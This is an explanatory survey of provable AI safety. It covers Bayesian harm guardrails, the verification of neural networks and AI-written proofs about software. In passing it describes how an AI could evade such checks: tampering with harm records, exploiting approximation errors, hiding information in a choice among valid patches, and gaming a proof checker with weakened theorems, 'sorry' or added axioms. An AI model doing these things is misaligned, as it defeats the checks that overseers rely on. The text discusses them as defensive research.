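Plausibility here means the posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, the posterior P(τ | D) of a theory τ after data D is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. Write r(τ) for the chance of harm according to τ, and τ* for the true theory. Let τ̃ be the cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior of all,

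$$P(\tau^*\mid D)\,r(\tau^*) \;\le\; P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,r(\tilde\tau) \;\le\; P(\tau^*\mid D)\,r(\tilde\tau).$$

The first inequality holds because τ̃ has the largest product, and the second because no theory has a higher posterior than τ*. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives r(τ*) ≤ r(τ̃), so the true chance of harm is no greater than the cautious theory's estimate.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the theories can be listed, that they all differ, that the true one is on the list with a prior above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Under these assumptions, with probability one, the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most probable, and the bound holds from some number of observations onwards. The theorem doesn't give that number, so an operator can't tell whether the bound already holds.

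The grid agent's data would not be independent draws, because each merge changes what the agent sees next. For such data, Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. This gives another bound on harm. To compute it, we rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept, so the highest estimate of harm among them is always an upper bound on the true theory's estimate.

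The guarantee makes the system more cautious. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the operator wants 99% confidence, α has to be below 1 in 100,000. A theory with a probability of about 0.001% can then be enough to block an action, and among so many theories, one will often predict disaster.

Bengio and colleagues saw this in an experiment with a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a reward was too high. The machine's rewards followed one of 1,024 possible rules, which served as the theories. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. Values in between gave results similar to averaging over all the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. With 1,024 equally likely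 theories, the theorem gives a guarantee only for α below about 0.001.

A bound on each action also has to be far stricter than the target for the whole period. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, would together have about a 93% chance of causing harm. If the grid agent makes 10,000 merges a year, a yearly risk limit of 1 in 10,000 allows each merge a risk of about 1 in 100 million.

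The computation may also be infeasible. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 theories, which a computer can easily go through, but 100 features give about 10³⁰. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to approximate the posteriors and find the cautious theory, but they list the resulting errors as an open problem because the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit them.

The data can also leave the meaning of "harm" ambiguous. Two theories might agree on everything except whether "harm" means that harm occurred or that somebody recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two. If an agent tampers with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest continuing to consider both theories and counting tampering itself as harm, so that the system avoids even the first instance.

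In the earlier formula, the Bayesian method moves some uncertainty about the world out of d and into the proved bound e. The term d still includes the chance that no theory on the list is true, that the approximation is poor, or that the data on harm are misleading. If the true theory is missing, the posterior may concentrate on the theories that best match ordinary data, and these can still be wrong about rare disasters.

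### Later work on the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the idea into a proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety policy. This partly addresses the ambiguity of ordinary language, because policy writers don't have to settle on one interpretation in advance.

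*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) changes what the guardrail measures. The guardrail withholds a prediction if giving it, rather than abstaining, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With a threshold of log 2, for example, the guardrail would withhold any prediction that at least doubled the odds of harm.

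Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining makes sense on a power grid, where a blackout is possible whatever the agent does. But abstaining can itself be dangerous, as when a fault needs urgent repair, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that the threshold then needs separate analysis. The paper also leaves people to decide which events count as harmful and how large an increase in risk is acceptable.

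All of this needs a predictor with consistent probabilities. The law of total probability requires that

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z),$$

where the cases z cover every possibility and don't overlap. Suppose a model puts the chance of an overload at 1% when someone asks directly. Asked in parts, it gives a 20% chance of a hot day, a 10% chance of an overload on a hot day and a 1% chance otherwise, which makes 2.8%. A guardrail with a threshold of 2% would then allow or block the same action depending on how someone put the question. The Scientist AI's training is meant to penalise such inconsistencies. Ordinary language models have no training of this kind, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier work in which their probability judgements broke even simpler rules.

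### The objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, and Ammann's replies

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds are the most substantial critics Ammann answers. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to simplified descriptions of the world, not to the world itself. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software would run as designed, but nobody proved that the craft would land. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

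Ammann replies that a sound over-approximation doesn't have to match the world in detail, and that a monitor can catch cases where it fails. She points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat as three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. She admits that the spring model had no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a crude model can be useful but doesn't show that it can support a guarantee. Her better reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit so that others can examine them.

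Critics most often use biology as their example. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI for biochemical design would produce only things that were provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson argues that only a simulation of a whole body could predict how dangerous a virus is.

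Ammann answers that a cautious test could be far simpler. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and she grants that it can't yet be done. It would also guarantee less than "safe for humans", because a DNA sequence can encode a toxin that harms people without any virus entering a cell.

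In a comment below Ammann's essay, Omohundro offers a still more modest version, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the proof shows only that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more feasible, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe.

Nobody has an adequate model of society either. Dickson doesn't expect anyone to prove that a chatbot will never misinform people, and Ammann agrees. She thinks natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety, and that the approach is unsuitable wherever the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. Listing every possible human reaction doesn't solve the problem, because if the list includes a reader who believes anything or an operator who opens every breaker, no action is provably safe. Hatfield-Dodds, also in a comment, calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations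 can avoid this and still be informative.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting point for answering the next objection, that nobody can specify harm. They say an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose the grid agent cuts off 10,000 customers to prevent a general collapse. The outcome is worse than normal supply, but the cut-off isn't harm by this definition if every alternative was at least as bad. To apply the definition, the verifier has to know what each alternative would have led to, how bad each outcome is and what counts as normal. Dalrymple and colleagues say that putting the definition into a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

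Ammann replies that most applications don't need a general definition. Engineers can specify which physical states a system must avoid, or require only that it stay in states from which a backup can recover it. This is convincing for the voltage on a power line but not for a chatbot, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong date.

Dickson also objects that a proof about the physical world needs complete and detailed data about the world's initial state, which nobody can collect. According to Ammann, this matters only for models that predict one exact course of events. If a meter shows a line at 80% of its capacity with an error of up to 3 percentage points, the verifier can prove the claim for every value between 77% and 83%. This answers the objection as long as the stated error is correct and doesn't grow too fast. In a chaotic system, the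 error does grow fast. If it starts at 3 points and doubles every hour, it reaches 96 points after five hours. Ammann therefore limits the approach to domains that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate.

Hatfield-Dodds's claim that the weights of large models are "completely intractable to reason about" is a weaker objection to this framework. Ammann largely agrees with him, but the guarantee covers the actions the verifier approves, so the model that proposes them can remain a black box. That model might still hide something harmful in an approved output. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the approved solution is the only one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. However, few programming tasks have a single correct solution, and an agent that can pick any of 1,024 acceptable patches can hide ten bits of information in its choice.

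### Closed domains and open-ended assistants

In a narrow, well-understood domain, engineers can turn most of these objections into quantities they can work on. They can express the mismatch between model and world as d, estimate it from records, and reduce it by monitoring. They can define harm as a list of physical limits and treat imperfect measurement as a range of starting values. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring a good idea but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. That would be right about a guarantee for the real world, but when the guarantee is relative to a model, an operator learns through monitoring that the model has failed.

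The objections about models and specifications still apply to open-ended assistants, and Ammann concedes much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous system needs to predict only the consequences of its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. A neural network that predicts well also doesn't give people a model they can audit.

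Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow guarantees, for power grids, water supplies and software, would leave a hostile AI or a human attacker with fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. That is a good reason to pursue them, but they wouldn't make the general assistant safe. Hatfield-Dodds also called the agenda "vaporware" because it had not been demonstrated. Another commenter thought this unfair because the framework was less than a year old, and the British funding agency ARIA and others were funding projects under way.

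The grid agent falls partly into each category. Engineers can model how a merged change would alter the flow on each line, and a verifier could check the result against the lines' limits. But the agent also reads engineers' explanations in ordinary English and judges whether a rule for cutting off customers is sensible. Nobody has a world model or a specification for those tasks.

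## Experiments: proofs about neural networks

Nobody has a specification for the grid agent's judgement, but researchers can state and prove narrower properties of neural networks, the kind of program that makes those judgements. A typical property is that an image classifier, a network that names the object in a picture, gives the same answer when every pixel changes slightly. Checking such properties is NP-complete in the worst case, but verifiers can now check many of them in seconds.

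### How a verifier works

In bound propagation, a verifier starts from a range of inputs and works out a range for each neuron, layer by layer, until it has a range that contains every output the network could produce from those inputs. This final range is usually wider than the true range of outputs, because the estimates at each layer can be too wide but never too narrow. The property holds if the whole range meets the specification. If part of the range doesn't, the network may still meet it, and the verifier needs a closer estimate.

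Consider a network that receives the error x in a demand forecast, on a scale from −1 to 1, and sets the extra power y that a generator supplies. It has two ReLU neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\ x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\ x-0.5),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

The operator wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, y is at most 1. This bound is too loose because it combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0. No input produces both, since the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x to be 0.5 or less.

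A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in x. Over this range, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never below (x − 0.5)/2, so

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2}-\frac{x-0.5}{2}=0.75.$$

That is closer, but still above 0.6, and a lower line with a different slope would not help. So the verifier splits the problem at x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on. Below that point, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. Above it, both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Together, the two cases prove that y never exceeds 0.5.

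Each split can double the number of cases, so a verifier needs linear bounds tight enough to settle most cases after few splits. The strongest current program, α,β-CROWN, tunes the slopes of its linear bounds, splits where the bounds remain too loose, and runs on a graphics processor.

### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen such programs on computers that cost the same to rent. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on some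 of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advisories across ranges of flight situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | One verdict throughout a region of encoded sentences | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000 to 680,000 | Grid limits nearly respected when loads vary slightly | 10 minutes on average | 68 of 69 |
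| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

In 2017, each proof about the collision-avoidance networks took Katz and colleagues about 11 minutes. Many proofs about the same networks now take about two seconds, partly because hardware has improved.

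We can infer little about networks in general from the overall 94%, because almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence filters, and the people who proposed the image benchmarks removed many easy cases. The table also shows that difficulty depends on more than size. α,β-CROWN settled every problem about VGG-16, a network with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), but failed on 77 problems about transformers with fewer than 80,000. In some of the VGG-16 problems only a single pixel changes, while transformers are hard to bound because attention multiplies uncertain quantities together. Even these transformers had been simplified for verification, as their designers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a type that is easier to verify.

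The power-flow benchmark is the closest to the grid operator's problem. Its networks predict how much each generator should produce, and the verifier checks that the prediction violates the limits on lines, voltages and generators by at most a small amount. The equations for these checks are part of the network under test, so the proof is relative to a world model. The proof covers small variations around one pattern of demand, and the people who proposed the benchmark acknowledge that these variations don't exactly match physical laws.

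Most of the other properties are local in the same way. A proof that a classifier's answer is stable around one photograph doesn't cover other photographs. One exception is a set of 12 problems about controllers, where the property must hold for every state within stated limits. α,β-CROWN settled all of these too, proving six and refuting six, but the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

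The sentence filters come closest to language. One is meant to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the filter then classifies. The benchmark's designers defined each problem by generating rewordings of a sentence and drawing the smallest box around the resulting lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but other rewordings may fall outside it. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although many of these counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence.

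Flan-U-PaLM, the Google model in Schuurmans' experiment, has 540 billion parameters. That is about 3,900 times as many as VGG-16 and about 7 million times as many as the larger of the vision transformers. Developers mostly keep the sizes of current frontier models secret.

### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some in the competition made mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from the fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Such errors are easy to expose only when another program finds a counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. These proofs may be genuine, but nobody knows the right answers to those problems, and ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

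Many verification methods use exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the limit may violate the property on one machine but not on another.

Much of the doubt about verifiers would go away if they produced proofs that a small, trusted program could check. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, though its organisers call doing so a longer-term goal. Until then, people have to trust the whole verifier, which matters more as AI starts to write verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second, was written largely by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which two researchers directed over two months. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track with no incorrect results. This lends some support to Tegmark and Omohundro's hope that AI will do most of the work of verification, but for now people have to trust Vibecheck's code rather than check its proofs.

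### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. The developer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and uses the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the most common answer if that answer has a large majority.

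More exactly, suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each pixel, and the leading answer has a probability of at least p, where p is more than a half. Then the leading answer stays the same for every input within a distance

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If σ is a quarter of the brightness range and p is 99%, then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change to the picture. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by only about 0.0015, less than half of one of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness.

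The formula is a theorem, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from a sample. If the network gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies, p is at least 99.93% with 99.9% confidence. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, even if the theorem is correct and the code has no bugs.

Sampling also limits the guaranteed radius, R. R is about 3.2σ with 10,000 unanimous copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000, so ten times as many copies increase it by less than a fifth. A much larger radius requires more noise, which hides the details that the network needs to tell similar objects apart. Training on noisy pictures helps, but the smoothed classifier still usually makes more mistakes on clean pictures than an ordinary one.

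Training networks to suit exact verifiers also lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. When the training allowed each pixel to change by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255, the networks classified 84% to 85% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove the answer correct and stable for 60% to 66%. With 8 steps, these figures fell to about 57% and 35%.

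Smoothing is poorly suited to the grid agent, whose inputs are code and text. The noise would have to be something like deleted or altered characters, and one missing character can stop a program from running. The agent would also have to read thousands of damaged copies of each change.

### Compact proofs

Neither method uses knowledge of how a particular network performs its task. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this knowledge makes proofs shorter. They wanted to prove bounds on accuracy over all inputs, rather than stability around a few of them.

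Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had a single layer with one attention head, which passes on a weighted average of information about the numbers in the sequence. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can run a model on all of them. Doing so proves the model's accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 models.

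The learned algorithm is simple. The head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by one, and copies what it gives weight to. In the sequence 12, 47, 30, 5, nearly all the weight falls on 47. The hard cases are sequences such as 46, 46, 46, 47, in which the right answer gets only about 53% of the weight.

Gross and colleagues used this understanding to cut the number of cases. The head passes on a weighted average, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. If the model gives the right answer for all sequences made up of 47, 5 and 12, and for all those made up of 47, 5 and 30, with 5 in last place each time, it must also be right about 12, 47, 30, 5. The proof therefore has to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers, so the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible inputs at each position. For sequences of 20 numbers,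 checking every case would take about 10³⁶ runs, while the cubic proof would need only about 25 times as much computation as it does for four numbers.

Shorter proofs group cases together. A number ten below the largest gets less than 1/200,000 of the weight that the largest gets, so the proof can assume the worst about what the head copies from such numbers without checking each one. Gross and colleagues also assume the worst about everything else that would take too much computation to explain. These assumptions keep the bound valid but make it weaker.

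| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate number of arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic: sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic: small numbers grouped together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The averaging trick roughly doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation, by using a small piece of understanding about the model. Suppose the model's margin in favour of the right answer is the sum of two parts that depend on the same input. For one value of the input the parts are −10 and +10, and for the other they are both 0, so the sum is always 0. Adding the worst case of each part separately gives −10 + 0 = −10. If a researcher knows that the second part depends almost entirely on this input, they can add its average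 for each value to the first part before taking the worst case, which gives the correct answer, 0.

The cubic bound is impressive for a proof that takes four million times less computation than running every sequence. But a safety case depends on the failure rate. The models fail on about 0.08% of sequences, while the cubic proof guarantees only that they fail on at most 4.7%, almost 60 times as many. A bound of this kind would be no use to an operator who can tolerate a risk of only 1 in 100 million per merge.

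The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that small errors add up. One matrix, which determines the attention weights, consists almost entirely of a single simple pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next, so ignoring the rest introduces little error. But the matrix is a product of four others. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of these separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

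Later work has extended the method to other small tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers obtained useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) and more general operations of the same kind, and that more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. The paper tries to automate part of the work with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features, but it leaves a formal proof to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, because a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. This may be their more immediate use, since it doesn't require a bound strong enough for a safety case.

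### Estimating behaviour without a proof

A less demanding approach is to estimate what the unexplained parts of a network typically do, rather than assume the worst. Gross and colleagues suggest this as a way to avoid the build-up of errors, citing *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022), which sets out the idea. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs.

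Mathematicians already reason this way about Goldbach's conjecture. About 7.85% of the whole numbers below a million are prime, and there are 500,000 ways to write a million as the sum of two positive whole numbers. If the two numbers were prime independently of each other, about 3,100 of these pairs would consist of two primes. But all primes above 2 are odd, and if one number in a pair is odd, the other is too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Accounting for this connection doubles the estimate to about 6,200. The actual count is 5,402. This argument doesn't prove the conjecture, but it gives a good reason to believe it, and anyone who notices another connection can improve the estimate.

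The same reasoning could apply to a network. Suppose 1,000 unexplained terms each raise or lower an output by 0.001. A proof has to allow for a total change of 1, in case every term changes the output in the same direction. If their directions are independent, the total is typically about 0.03. An estimator would use the smaller figure until someone found a reason for the terms to share a direction. Because the estimator works from the weights, it might detect a failure too rare to appear in a sample of outputs.

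The dangerous cases may be those in which the terms do line up. If training has left a mechanism that a particular phrase activates, the terms may look random on every ordinary input but all point the same way on an input containing that phrase. The estimate will then be much too low until somebody finds the mechanism. Such an estimate could still be useful evidence in a safety case, but the safety case would need a separate argument that nobody has overlooked such a mechanism.

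### Approaching language models

Several recent projects try to bring guarantees closer to real language models. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts an explicit description of each block (a repeating group of layers) in a transformer and measures how far the description's output differs from the block's. If no block can enlarge a difference that it receives, the total error is at most the sum of the blocks' errors. With 30 blocks and an error of 0.001 in each, that is 0.03. If every block could double a difference, the bound would be more than a million. *BlockCert* can't prove that no block in a real model enlarges differences, so it assumes this and measures the errors on a set of test prompts. It explicitly claims no formal guarantee for all inputs.

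Developers could train a model so that the assumption holds, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) cites experiments in which such limits reduced accuracy and gave guarantees only for very small changes. It instead proposes restricting the inputs to sets whose structure a verifier can exploit, such as all requests that fit a certain pattern. For the grid agent, this could cover a fixed form that staff use to request routine changes, but not an engineer's free-form explanation.

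*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to extend explanations of a transformer's behaviour on one input to a neighbourhood of similar inputs, in models up to the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. It uses a component that rescales the numbers inside the model at each layer, which limits how far a bound can grow. The limit is loose, however. In the smallest GPT-2, which represents each token by 768 numbers, the limit on the size of each number is about 28 before a final adjustment, while the typical size is 1.

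*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops a method for bounding the probability of rare unsafe events in a language model. This is closer to the operator's aim than earlier work on transformers, which mostly concerned stability under small changes. Someone still has to define precisely which events count as unsafe before any such bound can be used.

None of the experiments on verifiers, smoothing or compact proofs was designed to bound the chance that a large language model deceives people or takes a catastrophic action. Larger computers would not be enough, because the verifier would also need a specification of deception. Suppose the grid agent approves a change with the comment "the backup line can carry this load", and the line can't. The comment is a mistake if the agent has misread the line's rating, and a lie if it has read the rating correctly and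 wants the change to go through. The words are the same in both cases, so a specification of deception would have to refer to what the model believes and intends, and nobody knows how to define either in terms of its weights.

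## Experiments: proofs about the software around a model

The gate applies the same rule to every request, whether the agent that sent it is honest, mistaken or hostile. The grid operator can therefore prove that the gate blocks untested changes without defining deception or examining the agent's weights. The proof has to cover any requests the agent might send.

For every possible agent A, every change c and every time t, the operator wants to show that

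$$\text{merged}_A(c,t)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{passed}_A(c,t).$$

In words, if the gate has merged c by time t while A was working, then c had passed the tests by time t. The proof is by induction on the gate's steps. At the start the gate has merged nothing, so the statement is true. After that, only the program's one merge instruction could make it false, and the program reaches that instruction only after confirming that c passed. The proof uses no facts about A, so it would be the same for a model a thousand times larger.

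*PerMIT* (2026) applies this approach to agents that keep notes between sessions, where an attacker might plant text that misleads the agent later. One of its machine-checked theorems states that, under certain conditions on the transcript, two runs under different attacks end with the same operations, replies and protected records, whatever strategy the agent follows. The theorem covers a single user, and the machine-checked proofs don't extend to the version that many users share or to the paper's probability bounds.

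### Trusting a proof that nobody reads

Proofs about real programs are long and tedious, so people write them in a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. The user states a theorem and builds a proof, and the assistant's kernel, a small part of its code, checks every step. This removes the need to trust the proof's author, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped, but someone still has to check that the proved theorem is the one they asked for.

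An AI system that earns a reward for each accepted proof may learn to cheat. It could weaken the theorem, for instance by adding the condition that the change is empty. It could write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step. It could also add an axiom that the gate is never wrong, which Lean would accept without proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a prover that guards against such tricks. Its software freezes the theorem's statement, and a separate program rejects any file that contains "sorry" or uses an axiom outside an approved list.

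Axiom, a company that verifies software with AI agents, lists what its customers still have to trust, including the specification, the translation of their code into Lean (the "extraction"), the Lean kernel, and the program that compares the finished theorem with the original. People have to review the specification and the extraction, because only they know what they wanted to verify.

### seL4, CompCert and HACMS

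Before AI could write such proofs, experts spent years on them. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls which memory and devices each may use. In 2009 a team at the Australian research institute NICTA proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria developed CompCert, a C compiler, and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does.

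Researchers at Google DeepMind put the effort at twenty person-years for seL4 and six for CompCert, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The seL4 effort comes to more than two person-years per thousand lines of C, although nearly half of it went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse.

The proof seems to have made CompCert more reliable. Researchers at the University of Utah fed randomly generated programs to widely used C compilers and by 2011 had found more than 325 bugs. They tested CompCert for about six years of computer time and found no case where the proved parts produced wrong code, though they did find errors in parts that the proof didn't cover at the time.

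DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested verified software against human attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017 and rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter, the Little Bird, partly on seL4. The programme gave a team of attackers control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran the camera. They tried to reach the flight controls from there but failed.

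A hostile AI agent in a sandbox would be in much the same position as those attackers. But the camera didn't need to send commands to the flight controls, so the kernel could keep the two apart. The grid agent's job is to change the software that runs the grid, so the operator can't cut it off from that software.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking whether it crashes.

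Each fuzz test calls one entry point of a library, such as a function that decompresses a file. Claude turned these tests into theorems about 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems concern whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program may use, and an assertion is a condition programmers expect to always hold at a given point in the code. The guarantees apply to specified inputs smaller than 64 MB. There are far too many of these inputs for fuzzing to test them all.

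*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports proofs totaling 180 million lines, or about 750,000 lines per entry point. Rocq checked the proofs, which are too long for anyone to read.

If the property is false, no valid proof exists, but trying to find one can reveal the bug. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that Claude found hundreds of hidden bugs, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. In another bug, a counter could underflow during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. A 32-bit counter that can't hold negative numbers underflows when the program subtracts 1 from zero, and it jumps to 4,294,967,295. A program that uses the counter to limit how much it writes will then write far too much. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and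 more than 2 GB of memory, and fuzzers rarely try anything that large. Claude also repaired bugs and proved theorems about the repaired programs.

According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic says each guarantee holds only for the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs (which do one thing at a time) that are compiled into a single file for RISC-V processors and run on a mathematical model of Linux. They give no direct guarantee to a company that runs the same library on an ordinary server with many threads and a different processor. The property is also modest, since a decompressor that never crashed would satisfy it even if it always returned the wrong file.

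Anthropic's researchers could apply one simple property to many programs because every fuzz test already contained most of the specification. But to prove that a program computes the right result, someone has to define that result. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in AI model fees. Researchers first gave the system a trusted library and "contracts", which specify what each public function must do. The fees don't include any of the human work on those.

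The saving was smaller for a task that needed more new ideas. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that stops programs from misusing references to data. According to Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, the work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and came to 39,000 lines. Claude handled the routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies himself.

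### AlphaProof Code and Signal

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced much more ambitious proofs. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, took four weeks to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

It had two main parts. Tom's Hardware reports that about 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, which should establish that an ideal version of it protects messages. Another 5.3 million connect this to the compiled program. For that, the agents first had to write down what each instruction of an Arm processor does to the registers and memory, and how Linux responds when a program asks it for something. They could then prove, instruction by instruction, that the compiled program behaves as the specification requires. Joined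 together, the two parts show that the compiled program itself protects messages. (Kohli and Chaudhuri's own summary gives the total as "over three million lines", less than half of the press figure.)

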